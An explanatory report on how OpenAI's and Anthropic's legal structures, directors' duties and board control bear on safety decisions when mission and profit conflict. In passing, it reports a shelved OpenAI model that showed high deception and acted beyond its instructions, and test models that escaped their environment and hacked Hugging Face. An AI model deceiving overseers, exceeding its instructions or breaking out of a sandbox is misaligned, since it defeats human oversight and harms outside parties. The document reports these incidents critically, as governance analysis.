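# Who Is Responsible for AI Safety When a Lab's Public Mission and Its Profits Conflict

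## Why some AI companies adopted unusual legal forms

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies best known for the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, develop advanced AI systems and sell them for profit. Their founding documents also give each company a public mission, which amounts to making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Their founders chose unusual legal forms so that this mission would outrank profit, or at least weigh against it. Mission and profit conflict most plainly when a finished model would earn money now but its safety test results are unsatisfactory.

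OpenAI had to settle such a conflict in September 2026. It dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the company shelved the model because it showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

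OpenAI lost time and customers by holding the model back, though it said it would build later versions on the same base model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) pointed out that the news broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credited OpenAI with making the right decision. He doubted that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But he was alarmed that a private company made the decision at all. He argued that without a government body that can assess models before release, the public depends on the good intentions of companies that have strong financial reasons to press ahead.

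### Authority, duty and accountability

Being "responsible" for an AI model can mean having authority, duty or accountability. Authority is the power to release the model or keep it back. Duty is the legal obligation to make that choice with certain interests in view. Accountability is having to answer afterwards to a court, a public official or the stockholders if the choice was a bad one. Jackson praised OpenAI because it seemed to take its duty seriously, but he objected to its authority.

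Authority, duty and accountability often lie with different people. Jain explained the Astra decision to the press, but an executive who announces a decision may not have made it, and the directors above her have legal duties that she does not share. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". Because they cannot all go to court, enforcing the nonprofit's duty to them depends on very few officials.

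### Three legal forms

In an ordinary company, investors receive shares of stock, and the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the senior managers, approves the budget and makes the largest decisions, while the managers run the business from day to day. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and those it serves. In an ordinary company, those are above all the stockholders.

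Investors have especially strong influence over young technology companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the usual pattern in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in risky new businesses, ask for board seats to reduce their risk and receive preferred shares with privileges that other stockholders lack. Together they often hold most of the votes. If the company grows more slowly than planned, the next investors may demand a new board that they control. A chief executive who wants to delay a product for safety reasons therefore has to persuade people who may have invested because they expected quick growth.

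A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It must use its assets for its stated charitable purpose, so it cannot distribute its surplus to investors. Its directors owe their loyalty to that purpose, and no stockholder can vote them out for earning too little. But no stockholder is watching them either, which is one reason the attorney general oversees nonprofits.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. It is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its directors do not have to put stockholders' financial gain first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly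 for humanity's long-term benefit. Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, praised the form as "clear and durable" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

However, a duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each should get, so two boards could look at the same test results and, in good faith, reach opposite decisions. In a PBC with no further safeguards, stockholders also still elect the directors, so the people with the most to gain from a release choose who does the balancing. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a body outside the ordinary investors that picks all or most of the board.

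### Why the founders distrusted the ordinary company

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all started from the view that AI will affect society too broadly for purely corporate incentives to govern it. If an advanced system goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who are neither customers nor stockholders, and their losses don't appear in the company's accounts. Competition makes this worse, since a careful developer can lose customers to a hasty one. At OpenAI, personal mistrust also played a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes its founders as friends and rivals who did not quite trust one another to run a conventional business with such explosive potential.

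A company can state a public mission without adopting a special legal form. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, describes its mission in almost the same words as the other two, and Alphabet is a conventional for-profit corporation. The hybrid forms are meant to hold a company to its mission when its stockholders would prefer something else.

Lévesque doubts that these legal forms work. She thinks all the companies end up putting financial interest first, whatever their form. The Astra decision fits poorly with such a broad claim, although the company gave up fairly little by holding back one version while preparing its successor, and an ordinary company might also shelve a deceptive product for fear of lawsuits. Fan and Nguyen worry instead that companies that write public goals into their structure may neglect more basic parts of good governance. They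 would prefer corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

### Why they turned to investors anyway

A nonprofit can accept donations, but it has no shares to sell. That became a serious handicap once AI progress came to depend on data centres full of specialised chips. OpenAI said in an open letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that its goal of artificial general intelligence, or AI systems generally smarter than humans, would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined". By late 2025 Microsoft alone had invested $11.6 billion in OpenAI and promised at least $1.4 billion more. Few donors could give on that scale. A donor also gets no stake in return, whereas Microsoft had one of around 27 per cent, which it valued at $135 billion.

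Anthropic began as a company that could sell shares, and its need for money has grown with its success. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to figures Lévesque cites from its filings. That loss is small for a business growing so quickly, and its purchase commitments are a larger burden. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only by growing much further, raising more money, or both. It already had $131 billion in hand when it decided to sell shares to the public.

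The founders thus wanted investors' money without investors' control. An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's profits with a vote on who runs it, and the hybrid structures separate these two rights. Anthropic's trustees hold stock that elects directors but earns nothing, while several of its suppliers hold stock that shares in the profits but generally carries no vote. Bracy (2026) stressed in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its whole 26 per cent stake in the business and still control the board through a special class of shares called OpenAI Class N.

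Whether this separation works depends on how much investors can achieve without votes. A company that must keep raising money has to keep investors willing to fund it, no matter who elects its directors. Lévesque is sceptical largely for this reason.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic reached their present forms

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had his job back and the board's membership had changed.

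A year later OpenAI wanted to change form again to raise far larger sums. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also took part. Under pressure from both, OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 and proposed a PBC that the nonprofit would control. Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, in return for a list of commitments. Much of OpenAI's present governance is based on the restructuring agreements, which consist of her statement and a parallel memorandum with California. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business belongs to OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI PBC).

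Critics still objected to OpenAI's structure a year after it changed its legal form. They argued in their review, *OpenAI Report Card*, that almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's board, so they must put the mission first in one role while seeking a higher valuation in the other. A stock market listing would intensify that conflict, and OpenAI took a preliminary step towards one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

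Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had their own ideas about how to develop AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). They founded the company as a PBC in 2021 and in 2023 added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a new class of stock, held only by the trust, which lets it elect and remove a number of directors that would rise in stages. By October 2026, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, though one of those four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

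Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $119.5 billion before costs. Of this, $26 billion came from a separate sale of Class N stock, which generally carries no vote, to seven technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The listing, the largest in history, also brought in many new stockholders. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would ask them for patience in its first years while it spent billions of dollars.

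As a precaution before the sale, the founders arranged for a company they jointly own to receive a single share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

At the end of 2026 the two companies compare as follows.

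| | OpenAI PBC | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them. | The LTBT generally elects a majority. Stockholders elect the rest, and the founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of that vote. |
| Who can stop a release? | Management and the board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt one, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. | Management and the board. The LTBT's influence runs through the directors it elects. |

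## What the law requires of directors when safety and profit conflict

OpenAI PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe and to whom. Those duties depend on the company's legal form. OpenAI PBC is unusual even among public benefit corporations (PBCs) because its directors must disregard stockholders' profit when they make decisions about safety and security, though they may weigh it in all other decisions.

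### Ordinary companies and the business judgment rule

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must pursue its long-term value for stockholders. They can spend heavily on safety if they believe stockholders will eventually gain from it, but they cannot openly put another goal first. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist justified their takeover defence against eBay, a minority stockholder, as a way to preserve the site's culture of community service. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the defence down because it would not accept a policy that admittedly did not aim at the stockholders' economic benefit.

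Directors seldom lose such cases, because the business judgment rule protects them. A court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would serve the company. To overturn the decision, a stockholder must first disprove part of this presumption, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board hardly looked at the facts. Otherwise the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose, even one that turned out badly. The usual justification is that judges know less about business than directors, and that directors who feared liability for every loss would take too few risks. Delaware also lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

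The rule protects both cautious and hasty boards, since a board can cite the company's reputation to justify holding a model back or competition to justify releasing it.

Even so, an ordinary board cannot ignore safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors also may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit. This limit now matters for AI releases. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it fails to follow its own published Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates monitoring OpenAI's restructuring.

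### The duty to balance in a PBC

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law define the public benefit corporation (PBC) and its directors' duty. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Its board must balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people affected by the company's conduct, but the statute does not rank the three or set a minimum for any of them.

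Section 365 also makes the duty easy to satisfy. A director's balancing decision meets the standard if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. This test is close to the business judgment rule. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director whose wealth depends on the share price can still make these decisions. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the members of the public who stand to benefit.

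A duty to balance is hard to breach because almost any outcome can be described as a balance. If a PBC's board released a risky model, a stockholder who sued would have to show, for example, that the directors had a private stake in the outcome, knew almost nothing about the risk, or did not consider the public benefit at all. Showing that they gave safety little weight would not be enough. As of 2025, no court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter. One reason may be that only stockholders with large enough holdings can bring such a claim.

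The balancing duty is mainly useful to directors as a defence. The craigslist founders lost because they admitted that they were not trying to enrich stockholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could say the same about a particular decision and still win, as long as they had considered the stockholders' interests. A PBC's directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but they face little legal risk if they do not. Anthropic's directors have this duty.

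### OpenAI PBC's mission-only clause

OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, according to paragraph 8 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Paragraph 3 gives the company the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice secured the same commitment.

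Paragraph 8 relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages a corporation's business unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A company can therefore limit its board's discretion in advance, and investors buy their stock subject to those limits. OpenAI PBC's certificate leaves safety decisions to the board but bars it from basing them on some reasons that would otherwise be allowed.

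A stockholder who lost money through a delay might still challenge the clause. Under section 365, a PBC's board "shall" balance the three interests, and the stockholder could argue that a certificate cannot cancel a statutory duty. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) allows this kind of provision and that the stockholder knew about it when buying the stock. No court appears to have ruled on this question. OpenAI's position is politically stronger because two attorneys general made the clause a condition of the restructuring.

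The larger uncertainty is what counts as "safety and security". The memorandum does not define the phrase, and OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation by September 2026, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. Paragraph 8 partly settles the question by applying the mission-only clause to all actions and decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) take in that role. The SSC is the committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt a release. But its own remit is the safety and security of "model development and deployment", so the two definitions partly depend on each other. A contract between the nonprofit and the company may give more detail. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

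The clause also does not require the board to choose the safest option. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and people can benefit from an early release. A director may conclude that a model's value for medical research outweighs a small added risk of misuse. The clause only prevents the director from considering the stockholders' gains when making that judgment.

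### The nonprofit's directors

The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Paragraph 5 of the memorandum requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with the loyalty and care that Delaware law demands. This duty applies to everything they do as directors of the nonprofit, whereas the company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security. Most of these directors sit on both boards, so they have both duties.

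A nonprofit's directors may still consider money because it pays for charitable work, but they may not seek it for private persons. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes a certificate of incorporation that irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes. The certificate also barred any director, officer or other private person from benefiting from the nonprofit's income or assets.

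In practice the Foundation's financial interest overlaps with that of the investors. Its stake in OpenAI PBC was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a profitable release also enriches the charity. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed and could bias the SSC's release decisions. A director who wanted to release a model early could honestly describe the money as help for future grants, and an outsider would find it difficult to tell that motive from ordinary commercial ambition.

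### A three-month delay under each duty

Suppose a company has finished a model and its safety team asks for three more months of work. The delay would cost the company $2 billion in profit that it could never recover. It would also cut the chance that criminals use the model for a major cyberattack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Such an attack would cost the public $300 billion, so the delay would reduce the expected harm by $3 billion. The company would bear a tenth of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, so the delay would reduce its own expected losses by only $300 million.

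On these figures, the delay is worthwhile for society but costs stockholders a net $1.7 billion. The four kinds of director would have to approach the decision as follows.

| Director of | Must weigh | May weigh | May not weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary company | The $2 billion in profit and the $300 million saving | The wider public harm, as far as it could affect the company's long-term value | The public harm as a reason to leave stockholders worse off |
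| A PBC | The stockholders' loss, the harm to the public and the stated public benefit | Each of these as heavily as a reasonable person could | Personal gain |
| OpenAI PBC, on safety and security | The effects on the mission, including the $3 billion in expected harm | The company's finances, as far as a shortage of money would damage the mission | The stockholders' loss |
| A nonprofit | The effects on the mission | The nonprofit's own loss, as money for charitable work | Private investors' losses |

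If an ordinary board went strictly by the figures, it would release the model. It could lawfully delay if it decided that public trust would be worth more than $1.7 billion in the long run, and a court would almost certainly accept that decision. The board would get into legal trouble only if it recorded that stockholders would lose money permanently and that it had chosen to benefit the public at their expense.

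The PBC's board could record that. It could also read the safety team's estimate, give more weight to the certain loss than to the unlikely attack, and release the model. A court would probably uphold either decision.

OpenAI PBC's directors cannot count the $2 billion loss to stockholders. If the delay has no other drawback, they have no lawful reason to refuse it. They would need to find some harm to the mission, such as patients or researchers going three months without a better model, and weigh it against the $3 billion in harm that the delay prevents. The Foundation's directors would reason in much the same way. They could also count the Foundation's 26 per cent share of the lost profit, about $520 million, because it might have funded grants, but that sum is still much smaller than the harm prevented.

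The mission-only clause makes some decisions easier to challenge because it limits the reasons directors may act on. If the minutes showed that OpenAI PBC's board released the model to meet a revenue target, a court could find a breach without judging whether the release was wise. Careful directors would keep such a reason out of the minutes, so Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reaches its important decisions.

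### Where the duties become unclear

OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. If signing such a contract is a safety and security decision, OpenAI PBC's directors may consider only whether it helps AGI benefit all of humanity. Otherwise, they may also weigh the revenue. Supplying a model to a military customer is a form of deployment, which suggests that the clause covers at least the conditions of use, though probably not the price. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed the contract. The answer would at least show how the company classifies it.

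Even if the contract were classified as a safety matter, directors could still disagree about whether to sign it. Some could argue that a democratic country's armed forces should have the best AI, and others that arming one country does not benefit all of humanity. Both arguments are about the mission, and under the business judgment rule a court would have little reason to choose between them.

The clause is weakest when directors accept that a model carries some risk but argue that releasing it is safer than letting a careless competitor take the lead. OpenAI has long reasoned this way. The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation, states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Staying there costs a great deal of money, so a director can treat revenue as a means to the mission and thereby consider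 the financial interest that the clause excludes. This reasoning may be honest, since a bankrupt OpenAI could not make anyone else's AI safer, but it could justify nearly any profitable release.

In the same Charter, however, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would legally bind the company. The directors should therefore at least consider whether a rival deserves help, but a court would probably not order them to provide it.

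Other safety decisions never reach the directors. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The campaign rated OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the mission-only clause. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety management but weaker evidence that OpenAI breached that clause, because nothing public shows that directors made those decisions or considered profit when making them. A claim that the board failed to oversee safety, like the one against the ice cream maker's directors, would fit the facts better.

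### The dispute over leaving the LLC

Before October 2025, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, or LLC. Delaware law gives an LLC's owners almost complete freedom to set, by contract, the duties of the people who run it. Under OpenAI's LLC agreement, the company's duties to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This priority applied to every decision, including those about prices and partnerships.

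OpenAI wanted to replace the LLC with a PBC, and in May 2025 it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. Critics thought this still gave up the most important protection. In a letter that month, Not For Private Gain argued that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. It also warned that the attorneys general could protect the mission only through the nonprofit's board, so weakening the nonprofit would weaken their oversight too. The nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, but as Obsolete observed, that does not change what the directors must legally consider while in office.

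A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had complained to California's attorney general in April. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), it accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They denied that OpenAI was converting to a for-profit, arguing that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, including a veto over any change to the public benefit corporation's mission.

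The lawyers' main argument for the change was financial. They said many potential investors had declined to fund OpenAI because its structure did not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. Others had invested on condition that the structure would soon change. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not compete, companies without a charitable mission might gain control of AGI.

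However, the reply largely confirmed what the critics had said about the directors' duties. The lawyers described Microsoft's existing investment as one with "profit always subordinated to the social mission", but acknowledged that directors of the planned PBC would have to balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and other people affected. They relied on the nonprofit's power over the board to compensate for the mission's loss of priority. That power is a real safeguard, but it works only if the nonprofit's directors are willing to dismiss PBC directors for striking a balance that is lawful but that the nonprofit dislikes.

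The restructuring agreements partly restored the mission's priority by writing it into the certificate of incorporation, as the critics had proposed, but that priority now covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain called this "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. It regretted that the clause does not expressly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI PBC's directors consider opposing an AI safety bill that would reduce profits, they can probably treat the decision as ordinary business and count the savings as a reason to oppose the bill.

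The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern AGI, which had been central to the old arrangement. Because the nonprofit held that right and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialise AGI if that seemed best for humanity. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit has had to rely on its power over the board and its approval of safety and security decisions.

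### The missing word "safely"

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its annual tax filing, and the filings confirm this. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025, OpenAI shortened this to ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

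Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording in every filing from 2016 to 2024 and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in the 2022 filing, though earlier versions mentioned building "safe AI technology". The phrase about financial return had been in every filing since the first. Its removal fits the restructuring more closely than the removal of "safely" does, since a company that sells shares needs to generate a return.

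Willison notes that the US tax authority can use the mission line in a tax filing to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. But the directors' duties depend on the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI did not remove "safely" from the certificate's purpose when it changed the tax form. The original 2015 certificate gave the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and did not include "safely". OpenAI later amended the purpose, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the new wording in April 2025. The tax filing used the same sentence seven months later, which brought it into line with the certificate.

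Paragraph 3 of the memorandum preserved the certificate's mission in the restructuring. OpenAI PBC cannot change its own version without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents. The Delaware Department of Justice also described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which would support an argument that safety remains part of it. Still, the purpose the critics quoted refers to benefit and does not make safety a separate condition. A director can defend some added risk by pointing to a larger benefit for humanity, which would be harder if the certificate required AGI to benefit humanity safely.

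## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company's board

When OpenAI gave up the rule that the mission comes first in every decision, it pointed to the nonprofit's power over the company's board as the remaining safeguard. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds that power through its Class N stock. The legal terms are strong, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise.

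### What OpenAI Class N stock does

Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI PBC's directors as long as the Foundation holds OpenAI Class N stock. It can also remove them, and it can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake is a separate holding of common stock.

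If the Foundation decides that the company is neglecting its mission, the Foundation's board can vote to replace some or all of the company's directors. The new directors can then change the policy or dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation cannot give orders to the company's managers directly, except through its safety committee's power over releases. Before the restructuring it could, because the nonprofit managed the business. Not For Private Gain called the change "a significant downgrade". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, was reasonably happy with the new control rights but wanted the Foundation to be able to appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly. He argued that an extra layer between the two organisations makes a big difference when events move fast.

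The Foundation can remove directors, but so can the company's stockholders, by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate of incorporation. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on the present board of nine. The Foundation would fill the empty seats, so investors could not install their own candidates, but they could remove directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

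Investors would currently find it hard to win a vote to remove directors. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must support the removal. Investors could not reach that level without Microsoft's stake of around 27 per cent. If the Foundation sold its common stock, it would keep its power to appoint directors, but investors could remove them more easily.

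### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

OpenAI Class N stock would be worth little if the company could issue more of it to someone else or rewrite its certificate. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum therefore requires the Foundation's written approval before the company can do any of the following:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend the article of its certificate that states the mission.
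3. Sell material assets of the group, or agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investment contracts usually covers a merger or sale of the company.
4. Issue more OpenAI Class N stock.
5. Create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, or give existing stock that vote. There is an exception for some Class B common stock, such as shares issued to pay for an acquisition.
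6. Change its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that would disproportionately harm the holder of OpenAI Class N stock.

These approvals mostly protect the Foundation's position and give it little say over the business, since the company can set prices, sign supply contracts and lobby governments without asking. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six steps without approval.

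### How the Foundation could lose control

All six approval rights end if the Foundation no longer holds the stock, and under paragraph 2 the Foundation's own board decides whether to give it up. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. The memorandum does not require a special majority for that vote or reserve it for directors who have no seat on the company's board.

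The directors would still have to believe that giving up control served the mission. Under paragraph 19, they must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, as they must for a change of mission, before they consent to a change of control of the company or to an amendment that weakens the stock's rights. Voluntarily surrendering the stock would almost certainly count as a change of control, though the paragraph does not mention it explicitly. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The notice gives the state time to object, but paragraph 19 does not let it veto the proposal.

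A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would not by itself affect OpenAI Class N stock, because the company could sell shares that carry no vote for directors. However, companies often rearrange their share classes before they list, and OpenAI could need the Foundation's approval to do so. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing, and asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives.

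New shares would also shrink the Foundation's percentage of the common stock, which may already have happened. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 per cent if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole sum. Investors who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would then need about 86 per cent of the other shares instead of 90. But a listed company has many small stockholders who rarely act together, so a two-thirds vote might still be hard to organise.

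The more serious risk is that investors will offer a higher price for OpenAI if the Foundation gives up control, and that the Foundation's directors will accept. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes this less likely, because investors put enormous sums into the company even though they do not control its board. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar belong to a coalition that asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company fully discloses its governance risks to investors. Full disclosure might also help the Foundation, since investors who had read that a charity could overrule them would have less reason to complain when it did.

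### Who sits on the two boards

Every director of OpenAI PBC is also a director of the Foundation.

| | Foundation directors | Company directors | On both boards | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is the only company executive on either. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was at first the only director without a vote at the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added two chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Dina (2026) connected their appointments with the possible listing in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

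On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano became the second director to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI.

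Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. In the discussion that followed, he said he owned no OpenAI equity. He also acknowledged that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and had never addressed this publicly. Some readers took his silence as a sign that he might not speak out if the board ignored its duties, though one of them found his explanation reasonable.

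Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14 of the memorandum, which required that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides the safety committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had described this as a second Foundation director who would "transition" off the company's board. Instead, all the existing directors kept their company seats and the Foundation added a newcomer. Christiano clearly satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's condition, which asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board, though one could argue that he does not fit the memorandum's wording because he was not a "current" director when OpenAI signed it. Critics writing in the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026 accepted that the appointment met the requirement, but they called it the bare minimum and suspected a public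 relations move after that summer's safety incidents.

Two of the Foundation's eleven current directors do not sit on the company's board, too few to carry a decision on their own. Directors without company seats would form a majority only if four of the nine shared directors left the company's board and stayed on the Foundation's.

### What happens when directors supervise themselves

If the Foundation's board voted on removing the company's directors over a bad decision, nine of the eleven people voting would be the directors who had made it. A few of them might have opposed the decision and could join Kolter and Christiano in voting for removal. If the company's board had been unanimous, at least four of its members would have to change their minds for the removal to pass.

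Not For Private Gain concluded that if the shared directors are loyal primarily to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would then mainly protect the directors against large investors such as Microsoft. The campaign cited a Financial Times report from February 2025, when Elon Musk was trying to take over OpenAI. According to the report, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted bid. Stock that protects a board from investors can serve a mission or help directors keep their seats.

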